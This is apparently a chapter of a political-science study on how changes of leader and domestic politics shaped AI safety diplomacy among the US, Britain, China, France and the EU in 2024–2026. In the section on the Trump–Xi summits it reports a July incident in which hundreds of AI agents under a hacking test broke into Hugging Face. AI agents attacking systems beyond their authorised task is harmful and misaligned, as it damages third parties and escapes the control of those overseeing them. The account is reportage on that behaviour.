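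MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributes the survival of the core mission to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. He works for an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, so he has a reason to describe its support as broad. Still, companies had an interest in keeping a government partner for tests that need secret information. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2025 that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their systems.

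In July the administration published its main policy document, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, nevertheless welcomed a section stating that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks to national security. The plan includes headings on testing for those risks and on biosecurity. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it also called for deleting references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk. The administration was keeping the parts of the safety agenda that resembled defence policy while dropping those that Republicans considered left-wing.

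American leadership abroad shrank more than testing at home. The United States was the first chair of the international network of AI safety institutes, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In December 2025 the members removed the word "safety" from the network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States stayed in the network but did not back the second edition of the scientific report that ministers had commissioned at Bletchley. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) describes an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. A list from IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, includes China but not the United States. The panel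 gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, so taking part would have committed Washington to almost nothing.

### From Sunak to Starmer

Keir Starmer's Labour Party defeated Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, replacing both the leader and the supporting coalition. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Keeping this promise would have moved Britain further towards safety regulation than Sunak wanted to go. By early 2026 Starmer had not introduced a bill, and ministers had reportedly delayed it partly to stay aligned with Washington.

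Starmer put more effort into growth. His ministers asked Matt Clifford, who had organised the Bletchley summit for Sunak, to write the plan they published in January 2025. It proposed a large increase in public computing power and wider use of AI in public services, and recommended continued support for the safety institute. Starmer probably did not bring this agenda into office as a settled belief. In August 2024 his government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced under Sunak, and five months later it was promising far more computing power. A stagnant economy, which any prime minister would have faced, is a more likely cause.

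Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign in Paris was almost the opposite of America's. A government spokesperson quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance. The government also said that it did not deal adequately with national security. Taken at face value, the objection was that the summit had done too little about safety, and Sunak might well have made it too. Critics suspected that Britain simply did not want to side against Trump, which Downing Street denied. Britain could have had both motives. If the critics were even partly right, the American election contributed to Britain's refusal because Britain depends on the United States.

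Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that its work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* points out that safety can include misinformation from chatbots and wider effects on society, as well as cyberattacks.

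Kyle seems closer to the truth about the most serious dangers. The institute kept studying chemical and biological weapons, added a team on criminal misuse, and houses the secretariat of Bengio's report. But the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, two subjects on which the new American administration was already attacking European governments. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the benefits of AI depended on controlling its risks, thus presenting safety work as part of the growth plan. Coding every new name as a change of policy would make Britain look much more like the United States than it was. Britain renamed its institute nearly four months before the Americans renamed theirs, so it can't have been copying CAISI.

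Three other members of the network changed leaders without a comparable break. Japan went from Fumio Kishida to Shigeru Ishiba in October 2024 and to Sanae Takaichi a year later, all from the same party. In Canada, Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal, in March 2025. South Korea is the more useful case because its governing coalition changed too. Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the presidency in June 2025 after a court had removed Yoon Suk Yeol, and the country's AI law took effect under him as planned. All three countries were still in the network in December 2025, and all three had experts on Bengio's panel. This is only modest evidence of continuity, since belonging to the network requires little of a country, and Carney's AI minister said he would put less weight on regulation.

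### Macron and the Commission

France had the same president throughout, but the Paris summit was very different from Bletchley. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists innovation, investment, the environment and wide access as its main themes, and reports that Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity. A background note from the Élysée (2025), the French president's office, describes plans to attract business to Europe and turn European companies into international champions. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI on the eve of the summit.

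Macron was already warning in December 2023 that Europe might regulate technologies it would no longer invent, and France had a promising AI company, Mistral, to protect. The summit series now had a new host, who was free to choose the subject, as Clifford had told MPs. Someone who looked only for changes of government would miss this change, because the series had a new leader but France did not. Macron's preferences would have mattered much less if the series had had a permanent secretariat and a fixed agenda.

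Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission since 2019, is a better example of a real policy change under the same leader. Her Commission had proposed both the AI Act and a directive to help people sue for damage done by AI. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech, it announced that it would withdraw the directive. The Commission must have prepared that decision before it heard Vance, and the commissioner responsible denied that it was giving in to American pressure. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. But duties for developers of the most capable models took effect in August 2025, so Europe still ended the year with more binding safety law than it had at the start.

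The Commission's concern about competitiveness dates from before the American election, and Trump's threats over European technology rules probably strengthened it. The effects of the two can't be cleanly separated. But France and the Commission give a rough idea of how far policy would have moved without new leaders, with a shift towards investment and lighter rules that left the international agreements and the testing largely intact.

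### DeepSeek as a common shock

On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on many math and programming tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and the cost of the chips. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

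Trump's effect is hard to measure because he took office just as a new rival appeared. A structural theorist could argue that any American government would have turned away from safety when it saw its lead shrinking. In the assurance game, though, the release had two opposite effects. It made it look more feasible for China to race, which should lower an American leader's estimate of p, the chance that China would show restraint. It also showed that a lead might last only months, which should lower T, the payoff to racing alone, and so make restraint easier to justify.

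DeepSeek can't explain the repeal of order 14110. In December 2023, more than a year before R1, Trump promised to cancel the order, and he did so before the market reacted to the model. DeepSeek is more likely to have influenced Vance, who warned in Paris against cheap technology from authoritarian states. But every government at the summit had seen the same news, and Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, all American allies with reasons to fear Chinese technology, still signed the summit's statement. So did China, the supposed beneficiary. A defender of the structural view can correctly reply that only the United States had a lead to protect, but that doesn't explain Britain's refusal.

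The shock probably changed the mood more than it affected who signed. If one company could do this with limited computing power, France and India could hope to do the same, which gave their leaders a stronger reason to talk about investment.

### New Delhi, February 2026

A year later the United States did sign. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister since 2014, hosted the fourth summit and called it the AI Impact Summit. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, among the endorsers, along with the EU and a UN agency. Counts vary a little because of late additions. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 88 endorsers just after the summit, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reported 91 in March.

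The wide support came with much weaker language on safety. Only one of the seven themes, "Secure and Trusted AI", concerns the subject, and it takes up roughly 100 of about 800 words. In it, governments recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. They do not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The difference from Paris is easy to see from how often a few words occur:

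| Word | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | 0 |
| Governance | 5 | 0 |
| Voluntary | 1 | 10 |

The draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is dated nine days before the summit's final day and is nearly identical to the final text, so negotiators had settled nearly all the wording before the leaders met.

Trump was president on both occasions, so comparing the two American decisions holds the leader constant. The simplest explanation is that the text had moved into what Putnam would call the American win-set. Kratsios (2026), Trump's science and technology adviser, set out the limits of that win-set in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and instead offered help with buying American chips and models. Brookings concludes that Washington may accept cooperation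 that is voluntary and creates no new international authority. That is probably right, but an agreement that requires so little is a poor test of willingness to cooperate on safety.

Safety work was still part of the summit. Bengio presented his report, and researchers discussed how to test models whose abilities had outgrown the existing tests. The companies' new promises were about other matters. One, described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, was to collect evidence about AI's effects on jobs and productivity, and the other was to test models in more languages. Modi wanted AI to serve poorer countries, and he probably would not have made catastrophic risk the main subject even if Kamala Harris had won the American election.

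### Trump, or any Republican?

A structural theorist would stress above all that leaders with little else in common moved in the same direction during these two years. Starmer is on the centre-left, Macron in the centre, and Modi and Trump on the right. Countries behind in AI wanted investment and access, and the country in front wanted to stay there. This explains the general decline of safety as a theme very well, but it explains the American withdrawals less well, since the United States was also in front in 2023, when Biden signed his order and sent Harris to Bletchley.

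The domestic-institutions view explains those better. Trump depended on different people from Biden, and business welcomed the new line. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* also praised it; the institute is a free-market think tank whose dislike of regulation did not depend on Trump. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had endorsed Trump in July 2024, had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. The view also explains why voluntary tests for biological weapons survived. Few Republicans objected to them, whereas companies disliked compulsory reporting and conservatives disliked work on bias and misinformation.

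Supporters of the leader view can answer that Trump assembled this coalition and chose which part of it to please. Elon Musk, his largest donor, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and had backed California's safety bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed licensing powerful models in 2023. In July 2025 the Republican-led Senate voted 99 to 1 against an administration-backed ban on state AI laws, and that December Trump tried to restrict those laws by executive order. So the party would have tolerated a different policy, at least at home.

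The evidence that a leader's own beliefs mattered is strongest for Vance. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, days before Trump picked him as running mate, he argued that big technology companies were asking for regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He made the same argument in Paris. He had therefore stated the belief before taking office, as Saunders's method requires. Trump's record is mixed. In February 2024 he called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" in a television interview. In his first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which say AI should be robust, secure and safe, and Kratsios represented the country at the meeting. The same president and adviser had thus been willing to have the United States endorse international language on safety. By 2025, either their beliefs had changed, or their supporters and the politics of AI had.

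Another Republican president would have found it hard to keep Biden's order, because the party's 2024 platform called it "dangerous" and promised to repeal it. Trump's rivals for the nomination said little about AI diplomacy, so their likely policies have to be inferred from their views on related matters. Nikki Haley, as ambassador to the UN, had taken the United States out of its Human Rights Council, and would probably not have been eager to sign the Paris statement. Vivek Ramaswamy wanted developers to be liable for harm their systems caused. Ron DeSantis, as governor of Florida, proposed state rules on AI in December 2025 and objected to Trump's attempt to override such laws, though by then he had a reason to distinguish himself from the president. These differences concern domestic regulation, and none of the three had shown much interest in summits or safety institutes.

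Rough guesses make the division clearer. Harris governing with Republican supporters is hard to imagine, so the middle step between her and Trump is an ordinary Republican with much the same coalition as his.

| | Harris | Another Republican | Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of repealing order 14110 in the first month | 1% | 80% | 98% |
| Chance of refusing to sign in Paris | 15% | 65% | 90% |

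On these figures, replacing Harris with another Republican raises the chance of repeal by 79 percentage points, and replacing that Republican with Trump raises it by only 18 more. For the refusal in Paris, the increases are 50 and 25 points. The election therefore mattered a great deal to American policy, but most of its effect would have come with any Republican. Trump himself probably had more effect on the speed of the repeal and, because he chose Vance to give the speech, on its tone.

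The weakest figures are in the middle column. Trump had dominated his party for eight years, controlled the drafting of its platform, and promised to cancel the order seven months before the party adopted that platform. The platform is therefore not independent evidence of what Republicans would have wanted without him. If the chance of repeal was only 50% under a Republican president whose party Trump had never led, the split is 49 points for the party and 48 for Trump. The higher figure seems more likely, because business groups and free-market think tanks opposed this kind of regulation for their own reasons.

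## What happened when leaders stayed and policy changed, 2026

In February 2026 Trump's science adviser told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. In November, after meeting Xi Jinping in China, Trump said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July, gave AI little attention at first, but by the end of November he was calling for an urgent international agreement to keep humans in control of it.

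Each policy changed while the same leader stayed in office, so the leader's fixed traits alone can't explain the change. Waltz made a similar objection to theories of human nature, arguing that something constant can't explain why outcomes vary.

### Three meetings in six months

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They had trade and Taiwan to discuss, so they would probably have met whatever happened in AI. But that doesn't explain why they also talked about AI.

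Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the Beijing summit that the two delegations were discussing guardrails, meaning limits and precautions for powerful AI. They planned a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most capable models, according to AsiaOne, a news site in Singapore. Tests of Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, had prompted this worry in April by showing how good AI was becoming at finding weaknesses in software. Bessent's department was helping the 11 largest American banks fix such weaknesses in their own systems. Later in May, The Star reported that the administration was considering rules for vetting models that partly resembled the British institute's approach.

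American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before the Washington summit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls these their first AI dialogue, but Biden's officials had held talks in Geneva in 2024, so they were the first only of a new series. The summit produced two agreements on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, and a channel through which the governments could contact each other about serious incidents. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.

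An incident in July had helped show the need for such a channel. During a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If an American company's agents did this to a Chinese bank, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it, and a call might prevent retaliation. But there is no public evidence that the negotiators had this case in mind, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

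The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This goes further than the sentence Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less definite. Both governments put the Lima promise in writing, while no written statement from Shenzhen included the new understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In one interview, Bessent described the understanding both as involving humans in "any military decisions", which would cover a drone's choice of target, and as requiring a human before either side launches a "major military operation", which would not.

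### What each government reported

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* covers both governments' accounts of the September summit. For Shenzhen, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) carried the official news agency Xinhua's account, while the American account comes mostly from interviews and remarks to reporters.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
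| Incident channel and dialogue, September | Agreed, with the next meeting by November | Agreed, with a meeting in November |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Xinhua's report from Shenzhen still used "artificial intelligence" |
| Military decisions, November | Bessent: humans must always be involved | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
| Regulation, November | Trump: both leaders want moderate regulations and joint guardrails | Xi: the two countries should communicate and coordinate on safety risks |

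The governments agree about the channel and the dialogue, so these are the best-established results of the three summits. Xi's words in Shenzhen are compatible with Bessent's claim but do not confirm it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had also called for human control of AI during the September visit, so he may have been repeating his usual position.

Critics found little substance in the military understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than an enemy. The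 American forces have similar ambitions. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). Both militaries therefore have a reason to interpret "involved" loosely.

### No brakes, and fewer chips

Trump did not offer to slow American AI development. After the Washington summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and rejected any "globalist regulation" that might stifle it.

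On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the restrictions covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies could rent computing power without importing them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

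The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that the Commerce Department issued, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent runs the Treasury and was also the lead American official on relations with China, so he was responsible for much of both the effort to talk to China and the effort to contain it. He saw no conflict between them and told CNBC that the race and the military understanding were "two very different" matters. The rule also had a domestic motive. It came soon after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving a suspected Chinese agent, which had led to criticism of the Commerce Department's record on chip exports.

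Trump did not consistently trade access to chips for talks, either. When the delegations discussed guardrails in May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. In November it tightened the controls, and the two leaders still discussed guardrails.

Grieco's formula for relative gains, U = V − k(W − V), shows how one government can sensibly do both. U is what a deal is worth to a country, V is the country's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the weight it gives to falling behind. Suppose the United States and China would each gain 3 from a protocol against criminal hackers. Because the gains are equal, the deal is worth 3 to the United States whatever k is. Now suppose a joint limit on developing new models would give a gain of 2 to the United States, which is ahead, and 6 to China, which could use the time to catch up. The deal is then worth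 2 − 4k to the United States, and an American president should refuse it if k is above 0.5.

In 2026 the two governments made progress on hackers, accidents and unintended wars, where both would gain, but none on the pace of AI development. A structural theorist would have expected this from any two rivals once AI became dangerous enough to threaten both.

### Why did Trump change course?

The new dangers explain the timing best. Mythos appeared in April, and guardrails were on the agenda in Beijing in May. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September, two months after the agents attacked Hugging Face. This may be partly coincidence, since presidents meet only a few times a year and any agreement between them will follow some recent event. Still, Bessent discussed Mythos and the risk to banks while the first talks were under way.

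Bessent gave another reason in May, when he said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading. His account of China's motive is plausible. Matt Clifford thought China had been eager to talk in late 2023 because it felt far behind, and Trump assumed the same motive in September when he accused China of wanting to stop American progress.

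But the lead can't easily explain the American change. The United States was also ahead in 2025, when it showed little interest in such talks. DeepSeek's success that January may have made the lead look short, and perhaps it looked longer again by 2026. Even if so, a lead is only what Waltz called a permissive cause. It let the Americans talk without fearing they would have to accept China's terms, but it gave them no particular reason to start. Trump also used the lead as an argument against brakes on AI, so we can't predict a president's policy from his belief that his country is ahead.

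Trump's eventual policy also supports the structural view. Biden had restricted China's access to advanced chips from October 2022, and later agreed with Xi to hold talks on AI and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. By November 2026 Trump had combined much the same elements, although he had repealed Biden's AI order. He had come to act more like others in his position, as Lenin's diplomats did at Genoa.

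If this is right, the leader effect shrank as the dangers grew. Suppose we score each president's willingness to cooperate with China on AI safety from 0 to 10. Harris might have scored 6 both early in 2025 and late in 2026, while Trump rose from 1 to 4. The gap would have shrunk from 5 points to 2. These scores are invented, but they illustrate how the result of the 2024 election could have mattered even though Trump later changed his policy. Harris might have used the more than two years between the Geneva talks and those of September 2026 to negotiate, but she might also have got nowhere, since the Geneva meeting had achieved so little.

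The effect of domestic politics is harder to judge. Republicans suffered setbacks in the midterm elections on 3 November, and Trump spoke of moderate regulations a little over two weeks later. The result can't explain the discussions in May or the agreements in September, although Trump may have expected it. He also didn't clearly change direction afterwards. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai told Global Times that the meeting in Shenzhen showed the elections had not altered Trump's basic approach to China.

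Trump's supporters probably affected the limits of his new policy more than its timing. He told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Investors and technology companies would bear most of that loss. But banks had good reason to welcome a policy that kept Mythos away from criminals. So Trump's coalition may have stayed the same while part of it began to want more protection.

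There is less evidence that Trump learned anything new about AI, and his statements don't show a clear change of belief. In February 2024, before his second term, he called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing in the world. In November 2026 he called it almost completely good, with "some bad elements".

Personal rapport with Xi is also a weak explanation. CBS News described Trump's warmth towards Xi in September as unusual, and Trump called the welcome he received in China in November a sign of great respect. But his government issued the chip rule just before that visit, and rapport would not explain why the two men discussed AI in particular. The meetings may have mattered more as deadlines. Chinese officials can settle little without Xi, and three summits in a year gave both bureaucracies dates by which to have something ready.

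### Burnham's first four months

Burnham had even less of a record on AI than Trump. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) predicted that he would be less vocal about technology than Keir Starmer, who resigned in June. Before Burnham took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself, but hoped to use it to improve public services and to spread its benefits beyond London. Manthorpe also raised what turned out to be the right question, whether this attitude could survive "an AI shock".

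The new prime minister began with the cost of living, regional power and social care. According to Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, he abolished the technology department that Sunak had created in 2023, but let the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend cabinet and moved some AI policy into a new department at the centre of government. A week after taking office he posted a video asking whether AI could build a train, and people in the technology industry mocked it. The Financial Times, quoted by Barker (2026) in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as "largely peripheral" to him at this stage.

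Burnham had become more interested by September. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had warned of a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years, and Burnham faced questions in Parliament about the dangers. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that he agreed AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safe. Later that month he told the UN that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. According to Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas*, he wanted a single global set of principles and standards.

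In the last week of November a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

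At the same hearing he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes G20 leaders will agree in November 2027 in Manchester, where he made his name as regional mayor. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
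- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as its chair.

Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its leaders wrote that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that AI that improved itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their conclusion that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work for much more capable systems.

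### What changed his mind?

The dates do not support the idea that the letter and the attack converted a sceptical prime minister. Burnham gave his UN speech two months before the attack. The letter is dated 29 November, the day before the hearing, and he had asked for it. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a report by Politico, he wanted the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for his appearance. The letter is good evidence of what his experts believed, and they had probably told him much of it earlier, but he used it to make a case he had already decided to make.

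The attack probably made him treat the matter as more urgent. One of Politico's sources said it convinced him that things were getting serious. His associates described a slower change as reports of AI's progress accumulated, and said that Mark Carney, Emmanuel Macron, intelligence officials and even King Charles had told him how important AI was. Some officials thought, more cynically, that he needed an announcement for a 90-minute hearing. He and his team worked on the four principles the weekend before the hearing, which is consistent with either real alarm or the need for an announcement.

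Burnham is a better example of learning than Trump. He admitted that he had needed persuading to let an AI minister attend cabinet, which politicians rarely volunteer. But learning counts towards a leader effect only if someone else would have learned something different, or at a different time. The most plausible substitute is Starmer, who could have stayed on as prime minister. His ministers had already reacted to Mythos in April, when Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned businesses in *AI cyber threats* that AI could now do hacking that had required rare expertise. Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary until Burnham abolished her department, also says that the government was discussing a G20 presidency centred on AI before he arrived.

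So Burnham probably had little effect on whether Britain would use the G20 for AI diplomacy, but he may have had more effect on the terms. Starmer usually spoke of AI as a source of growth, and he might not have made human control the main theme. Burnham's team had also criticised Starmer's closeness to American technology companies. *Why Andy Burnham fears the future*, a hostile article from the Prosperity Institute, quotes one member of the team calling unfettered enthusiasm for technology "a vote-loser". The article is still useful evidence because it appeared before Burnham took office. The domestic-institutions view could therefore have predicted a cooler attitude to the companies, but it could hardly have predicted a warning that AI might build itself without human control.

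The change is also smaller than Burnham's language suggests. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. In October, Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). A Labour MP told Politico that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20. Some officials have a two-stage plan that would start with technical standards, which the companies could largely police themselves, and move later to a formal agreement on regulation. The United States, China or both would probably resist that agreement.

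Burnham told MPs that waiting until November 2027 to agree safeguards would be too late, though the Compact would not be ready before then. He is due to take over the G20 presidency from Trump at a meeting in Miami in mid-December. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the meeting, but officials do not expect a separate session on AI there.

### Why London and Washington responded differently

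The American and British governments both knew about Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. Trump responded with talks about emergencies and refused to slow down, while Burnham asked for common rules on how companies develop AI. The most obvious difference between the two countries is that the United States has most of the leading AI companies. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in July that a few American and Chinese companies dominate advanced AI, and that Britain could not be sure of access to what they build.

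A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a safety rule would cost the United States 80 and Britain 2, because most of the companies are American. It would prevent expected harm worth 50 to the United States and 10 to Britain. Even if Trump and Burnham held identical beliefs about the danger, Trump should oppose the rule, because the United States would lose 30 overall, and Burnham should support it, because Britain would gain 8. To support the rule, an American president would have to believe the harm was more than 60% greater than this estimate, while a British prime minister could believe it was only a quarter as great and still be in favour.

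This makes Burnham's proposal weaker evidence of personal conviction, since he is mostly asking other countries' companies to accept the costs. But Britain was in nearly the same position in February 2025, when Starmer refused to sign the much weaker statement in Paris. One possible reason is the harm Britain would suffer from annoying Washington. If that harm were 9, the rule in the example would leave Britain 1 worse off. Burnham seems to have been aware of the problem. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same speech to the UN he announced a partnership with the United States to defend critical infrastructure with AI, along with a G20 plan that Trump rejects.

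The two governments also experienced somewhat different shocks. The attack on the DWP hit a British ministry. According to Manthorpe, the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, another Anthropic model, had caused a "major panic" among people outside the United States who thought about AI. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British institute. An American president could see such events as signs of strength, but a British prime minister would see how much his country depended on decisions made elsewhere.

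Sunak also deserves some of the credit for Burnham's change. Officials at the institute Sunak founded in 2023 could test the models themselves and explain the results to Burnham. A study that treated the institute only as part of Britain's circumstances in 2026 would miss Sunak's influence, as Greenstein's warning implies. The United States has a similar body, CAISI, so an institute alone is not enough to produce a policy like Britain's.

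Fixed traits may still affect when leaders respond. Suppose each leader acts once the apparent danger, on a scale from 0 to 10, passes a personal threshold. If Sunak's threshold was 3 and Burnham's was 6, and the danger rose from 4 in 2023 to 7 in 2026, Sunak would have acted in 2023 and Burnham only in 2026, even if neither man had changed. Inferring their thresholds from when they acted would be circular, and neither man had said enough about advanced AI before becoming prime minister to provide independent evidence.

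Trump's beliefs are the best reason to think that the two responses differed because of the leaders themselves. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters after Shenzhen. In terms of the games, he thinks that T, the payoff to racing alone, is very high, and a leader who believes this should race however much he trusts the other side. But many American officials, including Bessent, share the belief, so another president might well have acted on it too. The same belief would have less effect on policy in Britain, because a prime minister who was sure that the winner would take everything would also know that Britain was unlikely to win.

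## Do public commitments bind leaders? Audience costs and AI pledges

If G20 leaders fail to agree the Manchester Compact in November 2027, British voters will know that Burnham proposed it. According to the theory of audience costs, this makes his promise more believable, because leaders who drop a public commitment lose support at home. But several governments have dropped or weakened commitments on AI since 2024, so either the losses were small or their leaders did not expect them.

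### Why a rival might believe a threat

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) tried to explain how governments on the edge of war convince each other that they are serious. Any leader can claim to be ready to fight, and a rival has no reason to believe the claim if bluffing carries no penalty. In Fearon's model, two states confront each other in public, and at every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on.

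An invented dispute over an island shows how this works. Giving up the island would cost a leader 2. If the leader has publicly threatened war, backing down costs a further 4, or 6 in all. The rival does not know how much this leader would suffer from a war:

- If war would cost the leader 1, the leader will fight with or without a threat.
- If war would cost 5, the leader will give way quietly when no threat is on record, since 2 is less than 5. After a threat, the same leader will fight, since 5 is less than 6.
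- If war would cost 12, the leader will back down even after a threat.

If a leader of the last kind bluffs and the rival gives in with probability r, the leader loses 6(1 − r) on average. Giving up the island at once would lose 2, so bluffing makes sense only if r is above 2/3. Without the audience cost, bluffing would make sense at any r above zero, so every leader would threaten and the rival would learn nothing from a threat. The audience cost keeps some bluffers quiet and gives some leaders who would otherwise have given way a reason to fight, so the rival should take a threat more seriously.

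Both leaders may lock themselves in before either learns how determined the other is, and then fight over an island that neither thought worth a war. Fearon expected democracies to do best in such contests because voters can remove a leader. He also assumed that both governments had taken the military balance into account before the crisis began, so in his model it has no further direct effect on who backs down. His model therefore makes domestic politics central to confrontations between armed states, where the structural view should be strongest.

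### When to break a promise

Scholars have since applied the idea to trade, investment and other agreements. A simplified rule is enough for a promise about AI. Let g be what a leader would gain by breaking the promise, a the political loss if voters notice and blame this leader, and q the chance that they do both. The leader breaks the promise when

g > q × a.

Suppose a prime minister has promised that no company may release a powerful model until a public body has tested it. Dropping the rule would attract investment worth 3, and being blamed for dropping it would mean a loss of 10. If the probability of blame, q, is 0.4, the expected loss is 4 and the prime minister keeps the rule. If q is 0.2, the expected loss is 2 and an equally honest prime minister drops it.

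q is easy to overestimate because three things have to happen before a broken promise hurts a leader. The promise has to be clear enough for people to recognise a breach, somebody has to discover and publicise the breach, and voters have to hold the leader responsible. If each has a 60% chance given the ones before it, q is only about 0.22.

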